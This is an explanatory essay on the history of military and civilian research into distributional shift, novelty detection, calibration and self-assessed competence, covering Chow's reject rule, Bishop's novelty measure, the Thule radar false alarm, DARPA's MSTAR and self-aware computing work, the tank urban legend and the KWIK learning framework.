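# Military Research on Novelty and Civilian AI Safety Research on Distributional Shift

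## Distributional shift, novelty and self-assessed competence

Distributional shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning system and the data it processes in use. A speech recognizer trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones, and a program trained to read scans from one hospital's machines may fail on another's. Military research agencies, above all the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, have asked for systems that detect unfamiliar situations and report how competent they are in them. Civilian researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing unintended harm, have asked for systems that stay reliable when conditions change and give a warning when they are unreliable.

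The similarity between the two requests raises the question of whether military demands for AI that notices the unfamiliar came before civilian safety work on the same problem, and whether they shaped it. The answer depends on what counts as the same problem, and the two literatures use overlapping words for different things.

### The basic terms

Machine learning treats data as draws from a probability distribution, which determines how often each input and each correct output occurs. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), an early research agenda for the civilian field, uses p₀ for the distribution the training data comes from and p∗ for the distribution after deployment. Distributional shift means that p₀ and p∗ differ.

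Covariate shift is the special case in which the frequency of inputs changes but the correct output for each input does not. If x is an input and y is its correct output, p₀(x) differs from p∗(x), but p₀(y|x), the distribution of y given x, equals p∗(y|x). For example, if fog becomes more common, a photograph of a truck in fog still shows a truck. If the users decide that pickup trucks now count as military vehicles, the correct output for a photograph of a pickup changes, so this is not covariate shift.

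An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data a model was trained on, but there is no agreed point at which an input becomes different enough to count. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a set of small test photographs in steps, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. There was no clear step at which the photographs became out-of-distribution.

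DARPA uses "novelty" in a broader sense. The Defense Sciences Office's 2019 call for proposals for the program *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* applies the word to situations that violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment or their interactions. An open world is a setting in which kinds of things and events can appear that neither the designer nor the training data covered. The call's examples of novelty include a game board of a different size and pieces that move in a new way. A chess program could meet such a rule change while every position on the board still looked ordinary, so novelty need not involve an out-of-distribution input. Civilian papers often use "novelty" more narrowly, for an object of a class the system never learned, such as a frog shown to a classifier of cats and dogs.

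Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence in its answers matches how often they are correct. When a calibrated system gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. Self-assessed competence is a system's own estimate of how well it will do a given task under given conditions. The program page for DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) describes systems with knowledge of their learned abilities, the conditions under which they learned them, and the situations in which their strategies apply. Unlike confidence in an individual answer, an estimate of competence can come before a mission starts, when a commander has to decide whether to send the machine.

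### More fog, then a sandstorm

Consider a program that detects vehicles in aerial photographs. All the numbers here are invented.

| Weather | Accuracy | Share in training (p₀) | Share in deployment (p∗) | Weight (p∗/p₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 90% | 20% | 0.22 |
| Fog | 60% | 10% | 80% | 8 |

On the training mix the detector scores 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. On the deployment mix it scores 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%. It still scores 95% in clear weather and 60% in fog, so the overall score falls only because fog makes up more of the deployment mix.

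Its makers could have predicted the fall without a single labelled photograph from the new place, provided they knew how often it is foggy there. The method is importance weighting, which *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) credits to a paper by Shimodaira from 2000. It rests on an identity:

average error under p∗ = average under p₀ of [ p∗(x)/p₀(x) × error on x ]

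In a test set of 1,000 labelled photographs in the training proportions, the detector gets 855 of the 900 clear ones right and 60 of the 100 foggy ones. Each clear photograph is then given a weight of about 0.22 and each foggy one a weight of 8. The weighted correct answers add up to 190 + 480 = 670 out of a weighted total of 1,000, which matches the detector's 67% accuracy on the deployment mix. The same weights can be used in retraining, where a mistake in fog then counts 36 times as much as a mistake in clear weather.

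The calculation holds only if fog in the new place looks like fog in the training photographs and the correct answers have stayed the same. Amodei and colleagues object that this assumption is very strong and untestable, because the labels needed to test it are missing at deployment, so a system built on it could fail silently. Large weights can also make the estimate unreliable. If only one training photograph in a thousand had shown fog, it would have carried a weight of 800 and determined four-fifths of the result by itself. The variance of the estimate can even be infinite when p₀ and p∗ differ greatly. Much of the existing work avoids this problem by assuming that the weights have an upper limit or that their exact values are known, according to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026).

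Now suppose the weather in deployment is 20% clear, 60% fog and 20% sandstorm, and the training data contain no sandstorms. For sandstorms p₀ is zero, so the weight is 0.2 divided by zero, which is undefined, and there is no training photograph to attach a weight to. The other two terms can still be added, but they give the wrong answer. Clear weather contributes 1 percentage point of error and fog contributes 24, for a predicted error of 25%. The prediction is the same however the detector performs in sandstorms, but the true error is 35% if it fails on half the sandstorm photographs and 45% if it fails on all of them.

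Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that, in general, importance weighting recovers the true expected loss when the training data cover every case that deployment can produce, and understates it when they do not. Their remedy uses a small set of labelled examples from deployment and trains directly on those that the original training data did not cover. It therefore requires somebody to notice the new condition and collect data about it first.

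A truck in a sandstorm is still a truck, so some researchers would also call this case covariate shift. The name matters less than whether the system's training covered the condition. If fog was in the training data and becomes more frequent, a calculation can correct for the change. A sandstorm that the designers assumed would not occur is novelty in DARPA's sense.

### Three abilities that come apart

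A system in a sandstorm needs three abilities. Robustness means continuing to give correct answers, novelty detection means flagging that the input is unfamiliar, and self-assessed competence means estimating how likely the answers are to be right. These abilities are related, since unfamiliar inputs often cause errors and a sensible system would be unsure in both cases, but experiments with image classifiers show that they can occur separately.

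A system can be robust without either of the others. A vehicle detector might cope well with sand because outlines remain recognizable, yet give no sign that anything has changed. In Guérin and colleagues' brightness test, the classifier was still right on four in five photographs after the first step, so an alarm that rejected those photographs would have discarded mostly correct answers.

They also simulated a perfect novelty detector, which rejected every image from outside the original collection and accepted every image from within it, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught. In the 18 experiments with entirely new classes, the median share caught was below 93%, so in at least half of them the detector missed more than 7% of the errors. It missed these because the classifier also makes mistakes on familiar images, which the detector accepts. The detector caught even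 fewer errors when images were altered or deliberately manipulated.

A system can assess its own competence accurately even when it performs poorly. Amodei and colleagues point to methods that estimate a model's error rate from unlabelled data. Where the model cannot answer accurately, such a method only has to output a large error estimate. Self-assessment also does not require novelty detection. The vehicle detector could report 95% confidence in clear weather and 60% in fog, and both figures could match its actual accuracy, even if it had no means of recognizing a sandstorm.

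Calibration alone is a weak form of this ability. A detector that attached 91.5% confidence to every answer would be perfectly calibrated on the training mix but overconfident by 24.5 points on the foggy one. Calibration also doesn't follow from accuracy. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ConvNeXt, a recent network, was right 86.2% of the time with a gap of 9.4 percentage points. The older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but its gap was only 3.8 points. A standard correction shrank ConvNeXt's gap to 1.6 points on familiar photographs. On badly corrupted ones, corrections of this type made the calibration of another recent network, EVA, worse.

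Much detection research has nonetheless used a classifier's uncertainty, or its internal features, as a stand-in for unfamiliarity. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this cannot work in general. A familiar photograph may be ambiguous, and an unfamiliar one may get a confident wrong label. For example, a classifier of cats and dogs can label an airplane as one of the two with high confidence. In one test, they showed dogs to a network that had learned only airplanes, cats and trucks, and so had never had to learn what separates a dog from a cat. A common feature-based detector reached an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random unfamiliar input as more unusual than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance.

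Improving one ability can even weaken the other. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) reports that the existing detection methods it compared performed worse on shifted inputs than a simple baseline, and proposes a training method meant to avoid this trade-off. Researchers also disagree about which ability a given input calls for. As *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) recounts, some think a model should cope with every change that leaves the correct answer intact, while others think it should reject an image that is too badly damaged.

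Civilian research has developed in separate fields along these lines. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found four fields that all claimed to detect a classifier's failures but each used its own tests. Who came first is therefore a separate question for each ability, because an early method for rejecting unknown objects is not evidence of early work on self-assessed competence.

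### Four possible relations between the communities

One community has precedence if it stated the problem, or had a working method, before the other. Dates settle which came first, provided they are for the same kind of thing. A call for proposals normally appears years before the results it funds, so the fair comparison is between a military call and a civilian statement of the problem, or between a military method and a civilian one. Precedence alone does not show that the two communities were in contact.

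Influence is a stronger claim because it means the later work would have gone differently without the earlier work. Showing it requires evidence that one piece of work came first and that its ideas had a channel to reach the other. A citation is good evidence if the later paper adopts a definition, method or test from the work it cites, but poor evidence if it is one of twenty in a list. Researchers who moved from military projects to civilian safety groups are another possible channel, as are shared code and data sets. The strongest evidence would combine several of these, such as a safety paper that cites a military project, uses its method and has one of its former members as an author. Influence can also run from civilian to military research, or change direction over the years.

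The two communities may instead have drawn on the same older work. If so, they would both cite that work but seldom cite each other. Similar mathematics is therefore weak evidence that one influenced the other. For example, if a military engineer and a safety researcher both use importance weighting, with weights p∗/p₀, each may have learned the idea from Shimodaira or from a statistics textbook, where the underlying identity is a standard result.

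Independent parallel work is the hardest to establish. Anyone who deploys machines can see that they fail in unfamiliar conditions, so two groups could easily notice the problem on their own. But the evidence for it is a lack of shared people, money, methods and citations, which counts only after a search of the places where contact would have left a trace, and conversations and closed meetings leave few traces. Separate vocabularies and tests are only weak evidence of independence, because Jaeger and colleagues found the same separation between civilian fields that cite some of the same papers.

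These relations can coexist. Military researchers could have been the first to study one ability, borrowed from civilian work on a second, and drawn on the same earlier work as civilian researchers for a third.

### Why military money is not proof of a military need

Funding is the easiest link to find, because papers acknowledge their grants, but it is also the easiest to overrate. A grant shows that an agency was willing to pay for the research, but not who first posed the problem. The researcher may have been working on it for years and described it in military terms to win the money, or the agency may have taken it from the academic literature.

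Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) suggest in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* that academic and military research influence each other, a relation they call "mutual enlistment". They assembled 7,187 documents from US Defense Department calls for research between 2007 and 2023 and read a selection closely. Techniques such as deep learning appeared in the calls shortly after becoming prominent in academic work. In successive versions of one social-science call from 2013, "belief formation" became "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm then in fashion. Calls for basic research also steered applicants toward military ends. For example, a 2024 fellowship for open-ended research required relevance to long-term national security needs. The evidence shows what agencies asked for, but not what the grantees then did.

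Military funding is also so common in American computer science that it is only weak evidence that military needs shaped a paper's ideas. Widder and colleagues report that the Defense Department provides 42% of Carnegie Mellon University's research funding. A Pentagon grant acknowledged in a paper from such a university is unsurprising whether or not a military need contributed to the idea. A lack of military funding does not rule out military influence either, since a civilian group can build on published military results without being paid by the military.

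The SAIL-ON call contains both motives. The Defense Sciences Office justified the program by citing the novel situations typical of military operations, and also noted that a handful of researchers had recently taken up open-set classification, in which some inputs belong to none of the known classes. There would be better evidence that a need shaped the work if a call contained a requirement found in no earlier academic paper, and funded researchers then changed their problem or their tests to meet it.

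## Recognizing unknown inputs before 2000

Whether military or civilian researchers came first depends partly on two kinds of work done before 2000: rules that let a machine decline to answer, and methods that detect unfamiliar inputs. Civilian engineers published early work on both. The military record from this period includes a famous false alarm at a missile warning radar and, in the 1990s, a large program of tests on radar images of vehicles.

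### Chow's reject rule

Worn type and electrical noise make printed characters hard for a machine to read, and a wrong digit in an account can cost more than having a clerk check an unclear one. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation, a business machine maker, treated the choice between identifying a character and leaving it for a clerk as a problem of statistical decision theory. He assigned a cost to each possible decision and looked for the recognizer with the lowest expected cost.

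Suppose that a correct answer costs 0, a rejected character costs 1 and an error costs 10. For each scan, the machine calculates the probability of every possible character. If it gives an answer that has probability P, it is wrong with probability 1 − P, so

expected cost of answering = 0 × P + 10 × (1 − P) = 10(1 − P)

This cost is lowest for the most probable character, so no other answer is worth considering. Call the probability of that character m, the machine's confidence. Rejecting always costs 1, so answering is cheaper when

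10(1 − m) < 1, which means m > 0.9

Suppose a character-reading machine incurs a loss of 10 for an error, 1 for a rejection and 0 for a correct answer. If it gives a 95% probability that a smudged mark is a 3, its expected loss from answering is 0.5, so it should answer. At 85% the expected loss is 1.5, so it should pass the mark to a clerk. In general, the machine should answer when its probability is above (e − r)/(e − c), where c, r and e are the losses for a correct answer, a rejection and an error. Raising the loss for an error to 100 would raise this threshold from 0.9 to 0.99. No other rule that uses the same probabilities has a lower average loss, because this one picks the option with the lower expected loss for every character. Researchers have since applied confidence thresholds to language models.

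The abstract of Chow's 1957 paper mentions minimizing errors for a given rate of rejection, and Highleyman (1962) credited Chow with the general solution. Later papers nevertheless often date the idea to 1970. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (2023), for example, credits the cost-based model to Chow's 1970 paper.

Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), showed how to calculate the error rate directly from the rejection rates at different thresholds. Suppose that lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.89 makes the machine answer another 2% of characters. Its confidence in each of these is between 89% and 90%, so between 10% and 11% of them will be wrong, and the overall error rate rises by about 0.2 percentage points. Adding up these increases gives the total error rate without anyone checking the answers. This is an early form of self-assessed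 competence, since it predicts how well the machine will do on a whole batch of work.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports better results with this method on remote-sensing images.

### An unknown vehicle

The rule also needs a complete list of classes. Take a recognizer that knows two equally common types of vehicle and receives an image of a third. The likelihood of an image under a class is how probable that image would be if the vehicle belonged to the class. Suppose the likelihood is 0.000001 under the first known class and 0.000000001 under the second. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for turning likelihoods into probabilities of classes, gives

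P(first class | image) = (0.5 × 0.000001) / (0.5 × 0.000001 + 0.5 × 0.000000001) ≈ 0.999

The recognizer assigns a probability of 99.9% to its answer, which makes the expected loss from answering 0.01, so it answers. The actual loss is 10 because the vehicle belongs to neither class. The recognizer would have answered even with a higher threshold of 0.99.

The image matches both classes very poorly, but the calculation uses only the ratio between the likelihoods, which is 1,000 to 1. An ordinary image of the first vehicle might have likelihoods of 0.1 and 0.0001, which give the same ratio, so the recognizer would be equally confident about both images.

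### The moonrise at Thule

On October 5, 1960, the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, indicated a massive Soviet missile attack on the United States. The radar was picking up its own signals reflected from the moon, which had risen. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) says the warning reached NORAD, the command that watched for attacks on North America, with a certainty of 99.9 percent. That this figure matches the one in the vehicle example is a coincidence, and nothing suggests that the station used Chow's rule, but the weakness is similar. The radar had correctly detected something large coming over the horizon, in the right place for a Soviet attack, but its designers had not allowed for the moon.

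Accounts of the next few minutes differ. Wright found that some describe the officers calmly checking the system, while others describe a "sense of panic". Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports that NORAD went to its maximum alert level. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) states that the report was "quickly understood to be false". This version is better documented because it cites a once-secret 1975 history by the Institute for Defense Analyses. Wright adds that scientists had a reliable fix within a few weeks.

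The people who judged the alarm false used information the radar did not have. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) reports that international tension was fairly low, the system was new, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York at the time.

Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist at Xerox and Stanford University, wrote his paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. In it he criticized the hopes people placed in program verification, the mathematical proof that a program is correct. He said the Defense Department had spent many millions of dollars on verification in ten years, and that a proof of correctness would not have prevented the Thule alarm.

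Smith's argument starts from how engineers build a computer system. They first model the part of the world that the system will deal with, then write the program in terms of that model. Every model has to leave things out, because nobody could reason about the world in all its detail. A proof of correctness compares only the program with the model, and Smith held that no theory existed of the relation between the model and the world. Yet the computer acts in the world, where the omitted details still have effects. A warning system could therefore match its specification perfectly and still report the moon as an attack.

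Smith found the same problem at traffic lights. Some lights detect waiting vehicles by their metal, and bicycles contain too little to be detected. He once saw a tractor halfway across an intersection when the other road's light turned green, because the designers' model of traffic didn't include vehicles that slow.

Smith saw feedback as a partial remedy. A robot arm that reaches for a wheel in the wrong place can sense that it has missed and try again. But this works only for a system that can detect its mistakes, revise its model and survive small failures. The launch-on-warning systems then under discussion would have made decisions in seconds, with no time for a person to intervene. Smith also thought that adding people was not a simple solution, because operators can fail to act as the designers expected, as they had at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

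Smith's description of the problem resembles the definition of novelty that DARPA's SAIL-ON call gave 34 years later. Both are based on violated assumptions. Smith, a civilian, drew a general argument from a military failure and applied it to military plans. But the argument concerned programs written by people, and he offered no method for a machine to detect that its own model had failed. Ladkin's *Limiting Program Verification* (1996) revisited the Thule case along with other computer failures, some so subtle that only experience had revealed them.

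### Measuring how common an input is

The denominator in the Bayes' rule calculation above, about 0.0000005, is the overall probability of the image, p(x). It is tiny because neither class would produce such an image, so it could have revealed that the vehicle was unknown. But the result of the division doesn't show how small p(x) was. Christopher Bishop's approach to novelty detection, developed in the early 1990s, models p(x) itself and treats a low value as a warning.

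Companies hesitated to use neural networks in industry because it was difficult to show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. Bishop (1994) addressed this problem in the journal article *Novelty Detection and Neural-Network Validation*. He identified inputs that differ significantly from the training data as an important source of errors, proposed a numerical measure of novelty, and studied how it related to the reliability of the network's outputs. His test case was a network that monitored the flow of oil in pipelines that carry a mixture of fluids. He had presented an early version of this work in *Neural network validation* (Bishop, 1993) while working at AEA Technology in Harwell, England.

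A common way to estimate p(x) is to place a small bell-shaped curve over each training example and add the curves. The total is high where training examples are dense and close to zero far from them. The system reports an input as novel if the total at that input is below a chosen threshold.

One can set the threshold with the same reasoning as Chow's by adding a class for "anything else". Suppose that 1% of vehicles are of unknown types, that the two known types share the remaining 99% equally, and that an unknown vehicle could produce any image with a likelihood of 0.001. These figures are invented. For the image in the earlier example, the three classes now have these weights:

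- first known class: 0.495 × 0.000001 = 0.000000495
- second known class: 0.495 × 0.000000001 ≈ 0.0000000005
- anything else: 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

The probability that the vehicle is unknown is about 95%, so the recognizer rejects it. For the ordinary image, with likelihoods of 0.1 and 0.0001, this probability is 0.02%, so the recognizer's output doesn't change.

The weak point is the figure of 0.001. If it is changed to 0.000001, the probability that the vehicle is unknown falls to 2%, the first known class gets 98%, and the recognizer answers wrongly again. Data cannot settle which figure to use, because nobody has a representative sample of things that nobody foresaw. Testing for a low p(x) also cannot replace Chow's rule. Smudged marks halfway between a 3 and an 8 may be common in the training data, so p(x) is high, but the machine should still decline to read them.

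Other civilian researchers worked on the same problem. In *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, Roberts and Tarassenko (1994) built a statistical model of a system's normal states and flagged whatever fell outside it. They applied the method to detecting epileptic seizures in medical recordings. Padhraic Smyth's *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* dealt with monitoring equipment for faults. Smyth worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds spacecraft for NASA. He stressed that the problem is worst when the available data cover only some of the possible faults.

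### Unknown vehicles in military radar

Military radar recognition systems had to handle unfamiliar conditions and unknown objects at the same time. Synthetic-aperture radar combines echoes recorded along an aircraft's path into a detailed image of the ground. In the 1990s DARPA sponsored the Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR) program to recognize vehicles in such images.

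*MSTAR extended operating conditions* (Keydel, Lee and Moore, 1996) explains that a recognizer comparing images with stored examples can handle only the situations in its library. MSTAR instead used models that predict what a vehicle would look like in a given situation. The program tested them under "extended operating conditions", which its designers chose to reflect real battlefields. A vehicle might be partly hidden or viewed by the radar from an unusual angle. It might have moved its turret or carry different equipment, and two vehicles of the same type might look slightly different.

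These conditions change how vehicles in the target library look, so they mainly test robustness. Vehicles outside the library, which the researchers called confusers, test novelty detection. Classifying inputs that may include such unknowns later came to be called open-set recognition.

Novak, Owirka and colleagues published one such test in *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (1997). They worked at Lincoln Laboratory on a DARPA project to help image analysts handle a growing number of radar images. Seven analysts and a supervisor typically needed about thirty minutes to produce a target report, and the new system was meant to let two analysts and a supervisor produce one in five minutes.

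An Air Force laboratory supplied the team with MSTAR images of 18 vehicles, collected in Alabama in the fall of 1995. The team built reference images, or templates, of ten vehicles, with 72 views of each. For every test image, the classifier calculated the average squared difference from the templates and returned either a vehicle type or "unknown". This difference measures how closely an image matches a template, so an image can match every template badly, whereas the probabilities in Chow's rule always add up to one. Six of the eight test vehicles were other examples of types that had templates. The other two, a Humvee and an M35 truck, were types without templates, so the classifier should have returned "unknown" for all 499 images of them.

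| Radar resolution | Humvee images rejected (of 244) | M35 images rejected (of 255) | Both together (of 499) | Correct on all test vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 187 | 251 | 438 (88%) | 93.9% |
| 0.5 m | 61 | 242 | 303 (61%) | 84.1% |
| 1.0 m | 22 | 175 | 197 (39%) | 45.4% |
| 0.3 m, enhanced | 223 | 248 | 471 (94%) | 96.4% |
| 1.0 m, enhanced | 93 | 230 | 323 (65%) | 73.4% |

A processing method had roughly doubled the resolution of the enhanced images. Without it, the classifier at 1.0 m misidentified 145 of the 244 Humvee images as an M113 armored personnel carrier. The rejection rate depended heavily on the unknown vehicle. At 0.5 m, the classifier rejected 95% of the truck images but only 25% of the Humvee images, so a test with the truck alone would have suggested that it was excellent at rejecting unknown vehicles. Two unknown vehicles are too few to predict how the system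 would treat a third.

The classifier also rejected vehicles it should have recognized. One of the T-72 tanks had fuel drums mounted on its rear, unlike the T-72 in the library, and at 0.3 m the classifier labeled it unknown in 39 of 255 images. A stricter rule would have correctly rejected more Humvees but also wrongly rejected more images of this T-72.

An earlier stage of the same system came closer to Bishop's idea. It measured how far an object's features were from those of the target training data, and discarded objects that were too far away. In 30 square kilometers of terrain without targets, the radar detector had picked out 905 false objects. When set to detect 95% of real targets, the distance test discarded 263 of these false objects. Another test, trained on examples of false objects as well as targets, discarded 537 at the same detection rate. The two tests used different features,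 so training on false objects may not explain the whole difference. Any benefit from such training is limited to the kinds of false objects that engineers can collect in advance.

MSTAR put unusual effort into testing. *MSTAR evaluation methodology* (Ross and Mossing, 1999) describes three years of regular independent evaluations, which also led the program to define how to assess whether a recognizer can be extended to new conditions. This is fairly good evidence that a military need shaped research, because the program built its tests around conditions drawn from battlefields.

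The civilian work was published first, however. Chow's rule came 40 years before Novak and colleagues' evaluation, and Bishop's first paper on novelty came four years before it. The 40-year gap is convincing evidence that Chow's work came first, but the four-year gap is less convincing for Bishop's, because military laboratories may publish late or not at all, and Lincoln Laboratory built the system partly from algorithms it already had. Novak and colleagues' article also shows no sign of borrowing from the civilian work. Its eight references cover radar, target recognition and defense, and include neither Chow nor Bishop.

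### The tank story

AI researchers have long told a story about an army that tried to train a neural network to find tanks. In the version told by Fraser (1998), the network learns to pick out photographs with a tank hidden behind trees. To check that it hasn't just memorized the photographs, the scientists test it on others they had kept in a vault, and it gets those right too. In the usual ending, it then fails on new photographs because the earlier ones with tanks were all taken in one kind of weather and those without tanks in another, and the network had learned to recognize the weather.

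There is little evidence that the tank story is true. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two critics of AI, told it in their 1992 essay *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* and already called it a legend. They placed it in the early days of the perceptron, a simple neural network from the late 1950s. Participants in a LessWrong forum discussion, *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, looked for earlier sources and found none. In his blog post *Detecting Tanks*, Jeff Kaufman considered whether the story came from a well-known collection of military images, but ruled this out because the essay predates the collection.

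Two recollections may explain where the story came from. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote that, about half a century earlier, he had attended a talk in Los Angeles on a network trained to detect tanks in a picture of a field. He recalled suggesting from the audience that the network had only learned to tell a sunny picture from a cloudy one. If he remembered correctly, the experiment was real, but the failure was his guess. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told a version in which the difference in brightness came from how the film was developed.

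Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer, collected many versions of the tank story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and concluded that the event probably never happened. The AI Incident Database nevertheless lists the story as Incident 29, in a record also titled *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* (2011).

The story entered AI safety writing despite doubts about its truth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's earliest writers, retold it in his 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* to show how a system can appear to work during development and fail when the context changes. He noted that it might be apocryphal. Branwen would prefer that people stop repeating it. In a passage that Mateos (2017) posted to a mailing list, he argues that the story exaggerates a real problem, and that writers should use documented examples and concentrate on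 larger risks, such as AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

The methods of Chow and Bishop might not have helped the network in the story. Its training photographs included both kinds of weather, so the network could confidently misclassify a new picture of an empty forest under a cloudy sky even if the picture resembled those photographs. The story is also poor evidence that military research influenced AI safety. Its setting is military, but the people known to have passed it on were civilians, and nobody has produced an army report as its source.

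## Machines that say “I don't know”, 2000 to 2016

The recognizers of the 1990s could reject an input but could not describe the limits of their own abilities. In the early 2000s DARPA began asking for computers that could describe those limits. University researchers later precisely defined two narrower ideas: a learner that answers accurately or not at all, and a classifier that rejects objects of unknown kinds.

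### "Systems that know what they're doing"

DARPA had recently revived its Information Processing Technology Office, with Ronald Brachman as director and Zachary Lemnios as his deputy. In *DARPA's New Cognitive Systems Vision*, Brachman and Lemnios (2002) argued that fast processors and cheap memory had encouraged engineers to build systems so large that people could hardly understand or maintain them. They said the additional parts also led to more faults and gave intruders more ways in.

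They proposed giving computers more responsibility for their own behavior. They wanted systems to learn from experience, explain what they were doing and why, work out what had gone wrong after an anomaly, and anticipate such anomalies in future. The ultimate goal was “systems that know what they're doing”. The first stage might be software with some self-awareness, which could help its programmers debug it. Although the two men mentioned an assistant for battlefield commanders, their main argument was about complexity and upkeep, which were equally serious problems in civilian computing.

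Nextgov's *DARPA aims for machine cognition* (March 2004) listed "self-aware reflection" among the elements the office considered necessary for a truly intelligent machine. By then the office was inviting proposals for an architecture. The Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet (R-2 Exhibit)* (2005) lists $149.8 million for the whole cognitive computing effort in fiscal 2005, with a planned rise to $309.2 million by 2011. That money also covered computer networks, knowledge bases and robots that cross rough ground, so it does not show how much DARPA spent on self-knowledge.

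Two items in the budget resemble later work. The Personalized Assistant that Learns program planned software that would question its user whenever its confidence in an inference fell below a threshold. This is Chow's reject rule, except that uncertain cases go to a commander rather than a clerk. The budget also described "reflective" processes, with which a system would evaluate its surroundings and its own capabilities before choosing what to do next. This description came 11 years before Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but it included no standard for how accurate the system's self-assessment had to be.

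### What "self-aware" meant

DARPA held a workshop on self-aware computer systems in Washington on April 27 and 28, 2004. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, prepared slides for it titled *What Will Self-Aware Computer Systems Be?* (McCarthy, 2004). He counted battery level and available memory among the easy things for a program to be aware of. His list also included "knowledge and lack of knowledge".

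Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri (2007), in *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems*, separated three abilities:

- Explicit self-awareness: the system has a model of itself, including its abilities, goals and knowledge, and can reason with that model and communicate it.
- Self-monitoring: the system checks its internal processes and intervenes in them, as an operating system does, without necessarily reasoning about them.
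- Self-explanation: the system can recount and justify its actions.

The workshop concentrated on explicit self-awareness, which did not require consciousness or a humanlike sense of self. Amir and colleagues borrowed McCarthy's example of a fish, which cannot review its past swimming to swim better, take lessons from a more experienced fish, or imagine a fish with a better design. A self-aware swimming robot could do all three.

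They wanted machines that could, among other things, reason about what they can and cannot do, find ways to gain new knowledge, and keep a critical view of their own beliefs. One proposed test was to ask a system whether anyone had used radar to identify landmarks in DARPA's robot vehicle contest. A self-aware system would work out that it did not know, that it needed somebody who did, and that the roboticist Sebastian Thrun might know or could suggest someone. Another test was Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which players see only their own pieces and must reason about what they and their opponents don't know.

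A few existing programs had some of these features. Researchers at the University of Maryland had built a "metacognitive loop", which monitors a system for events that differ from its expectations, assesses the type of problem, and starts a response. Standard reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, recovers slowly when the rewards suddenly change. In one study, adding even a minimal version of the loop improved performance considerably.

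The participants had no general theory or architecture, and Amir and colleagues concluded that the field still needed a focused challenge problem. They also conceded that a system can be robust and adaptive without explicit self-awareness, although many researchers expected that greater robustness would require it. They did not propose a way to measure whether a machine's account of its own knowledge was correct. In a retrospective, Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020), in *Integrated Artificial Intelligence Systems*, called the results of DARPA's work on integrated systems "quantum leaps" in machine intelligence. They had a stake in the work, and their judgment concerns the combination of many abilities rather than self-knowledge in particular.

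### KWIK: accurate or silent

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) mathematically defined one part of self-awareness. The three researchers worked at Rutgers University, acknowledged support from the National Science Foundation and DARPA, and published an extended version of the paper in 2011. Their framework, KWIK, came from the practical problem of how a reinforcement learning agent should explore.

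They illustrate it with an agent that travels repeatedly from a start to a goal by one of three routes. The cost of each stretch of road is a weighted sum of three features. The agent knows the features but not the weights. It first takes the middle route, which costs 13. A standard regression fitted to the costs it has seen could estimate 14 for each of the other routes, in which case the agent would take the middle route forever and never discover that the top route costs 12.

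A KWIK learner instead checks which costs follow from those it has already observed. The features of one unvisited stretch of the bottom route equal those of a stretch that cost 3 minus those of a stretch that cost 1. The unvisited stretch must therefore cost 2, whatever the weights are, and the whole bottom route must cost 14. The learner can't calculate the cost of the top route this way and reports that cost as unknown, so the agent tries the top route and finds that it costs less.

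The general definition takes the form of a repeated exchange between the learner and its environment:

1. The learner starts with a hypothesis class H, which is the set of rules that it considers possible, and two numbers, ε and δ.
2. The environment chooses the true rule from H and keeps it hidden.
3. The environment chooses an input.
4. The learner either predicts the output or answers "I don't know".
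5. After an "I don't know", the learner observes the correct output, possibly with some noise. After a prediction it observes nothing. The exchange then returns to step 3.

The accuracy parameter ε is the largest error allowed in a prediction, and a run fails if any prediction is off by more than ε. The failure parameter δ is the highest allowed probability that a run fails. With δ = 0.05, at least 95% of runs must contain no inaccurate predictions, which is much stricter than requiring 95% of predictions to be accurate.

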